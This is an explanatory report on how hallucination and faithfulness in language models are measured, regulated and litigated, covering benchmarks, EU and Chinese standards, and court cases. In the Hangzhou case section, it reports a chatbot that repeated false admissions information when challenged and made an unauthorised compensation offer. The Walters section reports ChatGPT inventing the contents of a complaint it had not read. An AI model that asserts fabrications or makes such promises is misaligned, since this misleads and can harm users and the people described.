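Later announcements are even harder to compare. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on prompts about medicine, law and finance. This is only a relative reduction, so the rate could have fallen from 2% to about 1%, or from 20% to 9.5%. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports an improvement in "capability hallucinations", which are misleading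 claims about what the model itself can do. Neither result measures whether a model's output is faithful to a source document.

### The same models on different tests

The table shows failure rates for several models, so lower is better. The FACTS Grounding rates count evasive answers as failures. FaithJudge, explained below, is a second measure from Vectara.

| Model | Vectara, short documents | Vectara, new articles | FaithJudge | FACTS Grounding, second version |
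|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9% | over 10% | | 30.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | | 11.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | | 6.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 13.6% | | 31.0% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% | | 45.3% |

Models' rankings, as well as their rates, vary between benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was unfaithful slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vectara's short documents, but failed more than twice as often on FACTS Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro was not in Vectara's top 25 but ranked fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese for both factuality and faithfulness errors, and ranked two versions of GPT-5 first and second.

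FaithJudge shows how much a model's measured rate can depend on the checker and the task. Tamber, Bao and colleagues developed it because existing hallucination detectors have limitations (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). It is an LLM judge prompted with examples of errors marked by people, and it covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates for 12 models that also appear on the old Vectara board, some in slightly different versions. OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort had the lowest rate of the 12 under HHEM, 0.8%, but the sixth lowest under FaithJudge, 12.5%. A version of DeepSeek's R1 had the highest rate under HHEM, 7.7%, but the third lowest under FaithJudge, 9.8%. The tasks also differ, so we can't attribute all of these changes in rate and rank to the checker.

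A checker's mistakes distort low rates the most. If r is the true share of unfaithful outputs, s the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of faithful outputs that it wrongly flags, the published rate is

$$r_{\text{published}} = s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose a checker catches 80% of unfaithful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. A model with a true unfaithfulness rate of 2% would then have a published rate of 6.5%, and a model with a true rate of 10% would have a published rate of 12.5%. The second model is unfaithful five times as often, but its published rate is only about twice as high. If the checker also wrongly flags one model's outputs more often because of their writing style, the published rates can even rank the models in the wrong order.

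Benchmarks also differ in how they treat true additions. Vectara instructs models not to use their own knowledge, and HHEM's only inputs are the article and the summary, so D should fail. FACTS Grounding also instructs models to use only the document, but its judges may pass claims that "do not require grounding". Judges might disagree about whether a familiar medical fact belongs in that category.

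### Does more reasoning help?

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered its hallucination rate on Vectara's short documents from 4.9% to 1.4%. The average summary grew from 84 to 96 words, so the improvement didn't come from writing less.

Other models on the same board don't show a consistent benefit from reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at the default setting and 5.1% at high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 4.4% without extended reasoning and 4.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V3. On Vectara's new articles, several well-known reasoning models had rates above 10%. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model check its claims against the article but also leads it to draw conclusions that the article doesn't contain. These results can't be used to test that explanation, because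 they don't separate such conclusions from other errors.

A published rate describes how a model performed with one setting, task, set of sources and measure. Changing any of these four can change the rate by more than the difference between two competing models. A buyer can use a leaderboard to choose which models to try, but a claim that a model "hallucinates 2% of the time" means little without these details.

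### Medical and legal work

None of these rates measures how often a model would misstate a patient's record. Vectara's new set includes medical and legal articles, but HHEM checks the outputs. FACTS Grounding also includes medical and legal documents, but its designers told the request writers to avoid requests that needed expert knowledge or mathematical and logical reasoning. Summarizing a long patient history or comparing two contracts would often need both.

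In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue that measures of hallucination lack validity unless experts help build them from the start. They prepared 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and answers, but the researchers wrote the medical questions from public material before a physician supplied plausible diagnoses. Their concern is reasonable, since people who don't practise medicine may not know which details a diagnosis depends on. However, the study compares models' answers with experts' answers rather than checking them against patient records, so it gives no rate of faithfulness errors.

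Their definition would also need to change for that purpose. They count a statement as a hallucination if it has no qualifying language and an expert finds it incoherent, false or unverified. Under this rule, "the drug may prevent strokes" could avoid being counted, although the trial report supports it no more than it supports output C's version. Hedges are useful in a diagnosis, where the truth is uncertain, but they don't make an invented finding in a summary faithful.

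The severity of errors matters in these settings, and a single rate doesn't measure it. Either leaderboard would count a discharge letter with a wrong dose and one with a wrong appointment time as one failure each. A useful hospital test would have clinicians compare letters with the patients' records, mark omissions as well as unsupported claims, and grade how much harm each error could do.

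## What do AI laws and technical standards require of accuracy?

The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to be accurate, and committees of experts are writing technical standards to help companies comply. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of faithfulness, and the standards seem unlikely to set one. American guidance doesn't set one either. A Chinese standard sets pass marks, but mostly for prohibited or harmful content.

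| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law, but these duties don't apply yet | A duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare it |
| prEN 18229-4 (European) | In preparation | Requirements and guidance on accuracy for AI systems in general |
| ISO/IEC 23282 (international) | Draft | Methods for calculating and reporting scores |
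| ISO/IEC TR 23281 (international) | Draft | A catalogue of language tasks, with no requirements |
| NIST AI 600-1 (United States) | Voluntary guidance | Suggested actions |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | Recommended standard, in effect | Sample sizes and pass marks, mainly for harmful content |

### The duty in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). It doesn't set a figure for "appropriate". The Act's introductory text explains that the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*). The same error rate could therefore be acceptable for one purpose and not for another, and a level that is appropriate in 2027 may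 be too low a few years later.

Article 15 does not specify how to measure accuracy, but requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with "metrology and benchmarking authorities". Recital 74 draws a comparison with EU law on measuring instruments, such as shop scales and petrol pumps. The rules for a shop scale specify how large an error it may have and which weights an inspector uses to check it, while generated text lacks comparable rules.

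Providers have a more concrete duty to tell customers, in the instructions for use, the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used. Under Article 13, which Davenport (2025) quotes in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, the instructions must give the level against which the provider tested and validated the system, the level that users can expect, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. For a summarisation tool, those circumstances would presumably include very long documents and languages that the provider hasn't tested.

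A provider who states that 30% of a tool's summaries contain unsupported claims may satisfy Article 13, but an authority could still find that this level of accuracy isn't appropriate under Article 15. The requirement to perform consistently also matters for software built on another company's language model, because the declared accuracy may no longer hold if the supplier replaces the model. Even models from the same company can have very different failure rates on the same test.

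### Chatbots and general-purpose models

These duties apply only to high-risk systems and fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The law firm Cooley describes two main groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products, such as medical devices and toys, that already have their own EU safety rules, which are listed in Annex I.

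An ordinary chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about medicine. If a patient pastes the drug trial report into a general chatbot and gets output B, which reverses the finding, Article 15 doesn't apply. Article 50 does apply to chatbots, but it concerns disclosure. Users must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark generated content. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the GPT and Claude families, have had separate obligations since August 2025, which don't include Article 15.

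The accuracy duty can still apply to these models indirectly. A company that builds recruitment software on a general-purpose model is the provider of a high-risk system, and has to declare the accuracy of the whole system, counting any mistakes the model makes. Most of the uses in the earlier sections, such as summarising news articles or answering questions about a report, involve no provider with this duty.

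Some summarisation tools in sensitive fields may also be exempt. In July 2026, the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the term doesn't cover systems used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation. A feature that summarises readings for a nurse might count as user assistance, although a wrong summary could lead to the wrong treatment. Article 6(3) of the Act also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task. Providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies, and must register it if they rely on this exemption. A provider might argue that a tool that only shortens case files performs such a task, but the argument would be weak if officials read the summary instead of the file, because an unfaithful summary could then change their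 decision.

### When the duty starts

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its introduction, delays to the technical standards were one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Cooley likewise writes that, under the original dates, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

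Some systems will have longer to comply. According to Cooley, a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new obligations. The obligations apply in full once the design changes significantly. For software based on language models, when the obligations apply will depend largely on whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change.

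### What the Commission means by "accuracy"

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks Europe's standards bodies to write the standards and defines accuracy as how well a system can do the job it was designed to do. The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric.

Davenport, who leads the European working group on the engineering side of AI standards, illustrates the distinction with a test for a cancer that 1% of patients have. A test that always reports "no cancer" is right 99% of the time but useless, like the checker in an earlier section that accepted every summary.

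The Commission's definition of accuracy is broader than faithfulness. Output E is faithful, but it leaves out the severe side effects, so it would count against the accuracy of a tool meant to inform patients about the trial. Output D adds a textbook fact about strokes, which could be fine for a tool that writes patient leaflets but an error for one that extracts trial results. A measure of faithfulness could therefore be one of several metrics for such a tool, but it couldn't measure accuracy by itself.

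The definition also gives the provider a lot of influence, because the provider decides what the system is designed to do. A company could describe its product as a tool for "first drafts that a professional will check" and defend lower accuracy than finished summaries would need. How reasonable that is depends on whether anyone checks the drafts.

The request requires standards under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their own metrics and levels. "Where justified", the standards should also establish metrics for particular kinds of system and measure them against "suitably defined levels". So the Commission allows a numerical requirement, for example on tools that summarise medical records, but doesn't insist on one.

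The request also limits which metrics are likely to qualify, because standards must reflect the state of the art. It describes this as consolidated findings that people in the field accept as good practice, and not necessarily the latest research "still in an experimental stage". Halperin's SF score, tested on ten answers about one company, would hardly meet that description. Checking claims against a source has a much longer record, but the models that do the checking change every few months, and a standard takes years to write.

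### How a harmonised standard works

Companies don't have to follow a European standard to comply with the Act, but following one makes compliance easier to demonstrate. As the European Commission explains, a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Authorities then have to prove that the system doesn't comply. A company that uses its own methods has to show that they meet the requirements.

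The Commission first asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the law. The presumption takes effect only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

By early December 2026, one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, had completed these steps. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to design, test and monitor its systems, rather than accuracy. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) reports that the draft failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy,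 dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. A provider who follows EN 18286 can show that it has a proper testing process, but the standard doesn't determine whether the test results are good enough.

The presumption also covers only what a standard itself specifies. Each harmonised standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. Under the Commission's request, a clause that only refers to another standard can't claim to cover the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. If the European accuracy standard only referred to an international document for its language metrics, using those metrics wouldn't by itself bring the presumption.

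### The European accuracy standard

The general standard on accuracy is still in preparation, and its number has changed. In February 2026, ETUC's newsletter listed a draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", that was about to go to the Commission for review before public comment. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and included no part on accuracy. Accuracy is now Part 4, and robustness is a separate Part 5. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the Part 4 project. A search for the old number may therefore turn up the wrong document.

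According to the brief scope on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, Part 4 will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on accuracy and isn't specific to any sector. A standard that must cover credit scoring, face recognition and summarisation can hardly set one pass mark for faithfulness. It will more likely regulate how a provider chooses a metric, justifies a level of accuracy and validates the test, which is what the Commission's request emphasises.

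Its timing is uncertain too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025, to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. They include a small drafting group for six of the most delayed standards. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal more than eight months after its public enquiry ended. If Part 4 takes as long, providers of Annex III systems may have little time to use it before December 2027.

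### The international draft on language systems

The document most closely related to faithfulness is ISO/IEC 23282, which covers evaluation methods for systems that process natural language. It comes from ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, and CEN and CENELEC are considering it in parallel as a European standard. DIN (2026) held its public enquiry on the draft from 4 September to 4 November 2026.

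According to the scope published by SFS, the Finnish standards body, the draft standard *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026) defines evaluation methods, offers guidance on selecting and interpreting them, and includes requirements for implementing the metrics. Nothing in the scope suggests that the draft sets minimum scores.

The draft's contents list, in DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), shows which methods it covers. For systems that generate text, the automatic metrics are:

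- BLEU and several versions of ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases;
- perplexity;
- character and word error rates, which count the changes needed to turn an output into a reference text;
- BERTScore, which compares embeddings;
- COMET, a trained model that predicts how people would rate a translation.

Apart from COMET, these are the kinds of score that failed to separate outputs A and B. The draft also has chapters on human evaluation and on analysis by several criteria, with separate headings for quality criteria and error criteria. Later chapters cover individual tasks, including question answering, summarisation, paraphrasing and the extraction of claims and facts.

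No heading in the draft mentions entailment, faithfulness, hallucination or language models as judges. But headings don't show what the clauses under them require. The error criteria could include unsupported additions, and "learned metrics" could cover an entailment model. The headings therefore suggest only that the draft doesn't treat faithfulness as a separate topic. The page counts also suggest this, with about five pages on metrics that match words and phrases and about one on summarisation.

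Davenport quotes clauses from an earlier version, which give an idea of its requirements. An evaluator who uses BLEU has to state how many reference texts each output has, whether capital letters matter, how the software splits text into tokens, whether it ignores punctuation, the maximum length of the word sequences, and how it averages the results. These rules are useful because BLEU scores from two laboratories often aren't comparable without this information. But an evaluator could follow all of them and still not know whether a summary reverses the meaning of its source.

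The earlier version also had guide values for translation. BLEU scores below 10 (out of 100) usually mean that readers don't recognise the text as a translation, and scores above 40 that they consider it a high-quality one. News in widely used languages typically scores between 30 and 45. Scores are usually lower for languages with many word endings, even when readers think the quality is the same. The values are meant to help people interpret scores and aren't pass marks. Applying them to summarisation would be a mistake. Measured against the first sentence of the trial report, output B, which reverses the finding, has a BLEU score of 66, while output A, which paraphrases it correctly, scores zero. By the guide values, B would count as high quality and A would not be recognisable as a translation.

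Davenport contrasts this with an ideal standard, which has a simple requirement and a matching test. For example, a seat belt clip must stay closed under a given force. Language tests are more complicated, even for easy tasks. To test whether a system can identify languages, someone has to decide how many samples to use and how long they should be. Five words may be enough to tell English from French, but telling American from British English takes far more. In September 2025, Davenport called this "an unknown area" for the working group and invited suggestions. A year later, the draft's chapter on test data and computing resources is about a page long.

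The companion document, ISO/IEC TR 23281, catalogues language tasks. Providers and authorities need common names for these tasks because the Commission defines accuracy by the task. The document is a technical report, so it can't contain requirements. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an earlier stage than 23282 has reached.

Other ISO projects may be more relevant. Luxembourg's list includes ISO/IEC 25590, on the quality of generative AI output, and ETUC's newsletter describes ISO/IEC 26200, on testing and performance criteria for large language models in areas such as healthcare and finance. The first is guidance, and the second was approved as a project only in early 2026, so neither is likely to give providers a faithfulness test soon.

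### The United States and China

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1). One of the twelve risks it describes is "confabulation", meaning false content that a system presents with confidence. The term also covers outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, so it includes both factuality and faithfulness errors. (Farquhar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for wrong answers that change at random.) The profile suggests actions such as checking the sources and citations in a system's outputs before and after release, and it warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. It is voluntary and sets no metric or threshold.

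NIST's January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, gives advice on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. Like ISO/IEC 23282, it covers how to measure but does not set a minimum acceptable result.

China has a general accuracy duty for generative AI services that are open to the public. The first draft of its rules, from April 2023, would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. This duty is much easier to meet because a provider can improve a system without reaching a particular level of accuracy.

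The numbers come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When they test a model by hand, they draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. With 1,000 questions, chance can move the result by about two percentage points either way, so a service close to the limit might pass one test and fail the next. A model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing by refusing everything, a problem that hallucination leaderboards handle in different ways.

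"Acceptable" here mostly means politically and socially safe. Most of the standard's 31 risks concern banned political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. Inaccuracy is listed mainly for services with high safety needs, such as medical information, where it means content that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream opinion. This is a loose test of factuality. Output C's claim that the drug prevents strokes might well pass, because it sounds medically plausible and the evaluator doesn't have to compare it with the trial report.

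## How have courts and regulators dealt with unfaithful output?

Courts have so far judged AI output one statement at a time, asking whether the statement was false, whether the company behind it took enough care, and sometimes whether anyone suffered a loss. None of the rulings covered here depended on a measured hallucination rate. A rate was the central issue only in an advertising dispute, in which Texas challenged the hallucination rate that Pieces Technologies gave for its summaries of hospital records.

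### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint that an American gun-rights group had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open documents online, but after repeated requests it produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The complaint contained no such accusation, and Walters sued for defamation.

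The output was unfaithful to a complaint that the model had never received. Anyone with the complaint could have spotted the error, but the model had nothing to check its summary against. The leaderboards described earlier don't measure this kind of failure because they always give the model the source document.

In May 2025, a Georgia court dismissed the claim on three independent grounds, according to *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026). One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about mistakes. Riehl knew from experience that it invented things, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Another ground was that Walters had suffered no damage, which Walters admitted under questioning.

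The remaining ground, fault, is the one on which a measured rate could have mattered. The ordinary test for negligence compares a publisher's conduct with that of a reasonable publisher in the same position. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Walters argued instead that it was negligent to release a product known to hallucinate. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful it had been, which is strict liability and not negligence. (As a public figure, Walters also had to meet a harder test, that OpenAI knew the statement was false or knew that it was likely to be spreading false information.)

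Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard, and so will probably always meet it. Error rates would give a court a less circular basis for judgment. An expert for Walters could have tested how often ChatGPT and its rivals invent the contents of a document they can't open. Neither Goldman nor Loeb & Loeb mentions any such figure from either side. Because the evidence was so one-sided, the ruling is a poor guide to how a court would treat a developer whose models did much worse than its competitors'.

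### A duty of means in Hangzhou

China's first ruling on harm from a hallucination concerned a chatbot that misled its own user. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report of the judgment in the Zhejiang newspaper 浙江法治报, the user asked an app about applying to a university in June 2025 and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the app repeated the error and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information proved wrong. It acknowledged the error only after the user gave it the university's own admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

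The court dismissed the claim. The offer of compensation didn't bind the company, because software has no legal personality and the company had never agreed to honour what the app generated. The court also classed the app as a service, not a product, so strict liability for defective products didn't apply and the company could be liable only if it was at fault.

One of the court's four reasons for this classification was that such a service has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. The lack of an accepted accuracy test therefore helped the provider. A recognised test of faithfulness would weaken that reason, at least for apps with a defined task such as summarising contracts. The other three reasons would still apply: the content isn't usually highly dangerous, the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control it, and strict liability could hold back the industry.

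The judgment sets out three duties of care. A provider must strictly screen for illegal content. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them immediately where important interests are at stake. It must also use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University commenting in the newspaper, explains that the first duty concerns results, so illegal output is enough to show fault, while the accuracy duty concerns means, so a wrong answer isn't enough if the provider used reasonable methods. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the Chinese approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy".

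This provider had put warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The court found these measures sufficient. The user also had no evidence of a missed application or any other loss.

But using retrieval doesn't prove that the app's answers follow the retrieved text, as the failure rates on FACTS Grounding show. The newspaper's report mentions no test of the app's accuracy. A court could ask for one and still apply the duty of means, since a provider that never measures its errors can hardly know whether its methods are reasonable.

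### The case against Baidu

Baidu also lost under a fault-based approach. In September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found Baidu's AI answers falsely stating that Li had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of Li in a lawyer's robe. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that Li sent a legal letter and complained repeatedly, but the false claims never fully disappeared. Li then sued for deletion, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, and damages that included 150,000 yuan for lost work.

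Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable accidents of a young technology. The trial and appeal courts both found Baidu at fault and liable for harming Li's reputation. They awarded no money, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken steps to fix the problem. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) covers what appears to be the same case, and notes that the judges did not impose strict liability.

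The facts of the two Chinese cases help explain why their results differed. The Hangzhou court said the user was claiming a purely economic loss, so the provider had acted unlawfully only if it had breached a duty of care. The court contrasted this with harm to rights such as reputation, which Li had suffered. Li had also told Baidu about the error, and the Hangzhou user hadn't shown any harm.

A company that measures its own errors would also struggle to sustain Baidu's argument about foreseeability. A company that publishes a hallucination rate of 2% has admitted that some of its answers will be wrong. The rate doesn't show which ones, but Li's complaints had already identified the ones at issue.

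By September 2026, Li had received a written apology, according to NetEase's *AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). The same headline adds that the AI now seems to block Li's name. If so, the fix resembles a model that improves its hallucination rate by refusing requests: the false sentence is gone, but so is any accurate answer about Li. (Future Chinese cases may go differently, because the country's top court issued rules for deepfakes and other AI disputes that month.)

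### Companies answer for their own chatbots

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on the same site that ruled out requests made after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

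The chatbot's reply contradicted the page it linked to, which is the simplest form of faithfulness error. But nobody knows whether a language model wrote the reply. The Civil Resolution Tribunal noted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the reply may well have been scripted.

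The legal standard was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare.

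An appeal court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. The chatbot of a cosmetic-treatment company had falsely described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and a consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court held the doctors, who run the company, responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had been trained on or given. It banned the claims but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. On this reasoning, an operator is liable even when its chatbot faithfully repeats an outdated or mistaken document.

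DLA Piper concludes that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots. That fits Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where the Canadian tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care and Air Canada lost partly because it produced hardly any evidence. An airline that could show it regularly tested its chatbot against its current policies would have had a serious argument, but it might still have lost because the tribunal put so much weight on the customer's reasonable trust.

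Some legislatures are barring the argument that the AI acted on its own. DLA Piper describes a 2025 California law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and test results could count for or against them there.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

The German ruling most directly relevant to faithfulness is a preliminary one from May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the system had confused the publishers with other companies, and that none of the linked pages connected them to those companies.

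German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant in any wrong, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The regional court in Munich refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court reasoned that an overview is a new text with assertions that the cited pages don't contain, so Google is responsible for it as its own content. The court also rejected the argument that users should verify the answer themselves, because the overview could be understood on its own and gave no sign of being unreliable.

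The court also considered whether Google could have caught the error. It said that only Google could check its overviews, at the least by "comparing the underlying third-party websites with its own statements", which is a faithfulness check. The court didn't say how good the check would have to be. The error was a confusion between companies, and comparing each claim with the linked pages has a fair chance of finding it. But the strong checkers tested earlier still miss about a fifth of unsupported claims, so a company that ran such a check could still publish similar errors.

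Unsupported content isn't unlawful in itself, however. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* identifies the legal basis as a company's right to stop anyone from spreading false factual claims about it. The missing support mattered because it showed that the claims were Google's own. If a linked page had made the same accusations, the publishers could have sued its owner, and one of the court's arguments for holding Google directly liable would have been weaker.

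The Decoder cites an analysis by Oumi, an AI startup, which found that AI Overviews answered correctly 91% of the time, but that the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct answers. About half of all answers were therefore true but unfaithful to their linked sources. Nobody could bring a claim like the publishers' over those answers. The 91% accuracy rate wouldn't have helped Google, because an injunction bans particular statements entirely, however accurate the system is on everything else.

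Google said in June that the decision wasn't yet final. Vetrugno lists three other German rulings that point the same way. One is the Hamm ruling. In another, a Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for falsely claiming that an association received government funding. The OECD also recorded this case in *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In the third, a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle under competition law. Vetrugno calls this convergence, and the rulings do seem to be converging, but the Federal Court of Justice hasn't ruled yet.

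### Pieces Technologies and its "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' care inside hospitals' electronic records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. It also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate.

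Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office had concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety, according to *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* in Becker's Hospital Review. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the settlement concerned only that rate. The dispute ended without a public finding of the true rate.

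The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the state. If Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must state clearly what the metric means and how it was calculated. It must also give hospitals accurate information about its products' limits, so that staff know how far to rely on the products. The promise lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. According to Pieces' statement in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, the settlement included no financial penalty.

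Without these disclosures, "less than 1 per 100,000" means very little. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, up to about 54 of them could have contained a severe hallucination. If it is per claim, and a summary has 20 claims, there could have been about 1,080 severe hallucinations in total. Readers also need to know what counts as "severe" and who looked for the errors. Automatic checkers make far too many mistakes to support such a figure, and checking by hand would require a very large sample.

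Texas required Pieces to explain the level of accuracy it claimed, but not to reach any particular level. In this respect, the settlement resembles the AI Act's duty to declare accuracy metrics, but it is narrower because it requires an explanation only if the company advertises a figure.

The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach in 2025 with Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the Commission cited tests that found 53% accuracy on general text. The Commission's order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The product was unrelated to faithfulness, but a measured rate did decide the matter in this case, because Workado had advertised a specific figure that could be tested.

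### Data protection and human review

People whom a model describes falsely can also turn to data protection law. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that aren't. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority because ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man, whom it identified by full name, had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The output also included some details that resembled his real life.

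The complaint has moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in mid-October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Jansen also addresses the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and says it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The murder story seems to qualify as personal data, since it mixed real details with false ones.

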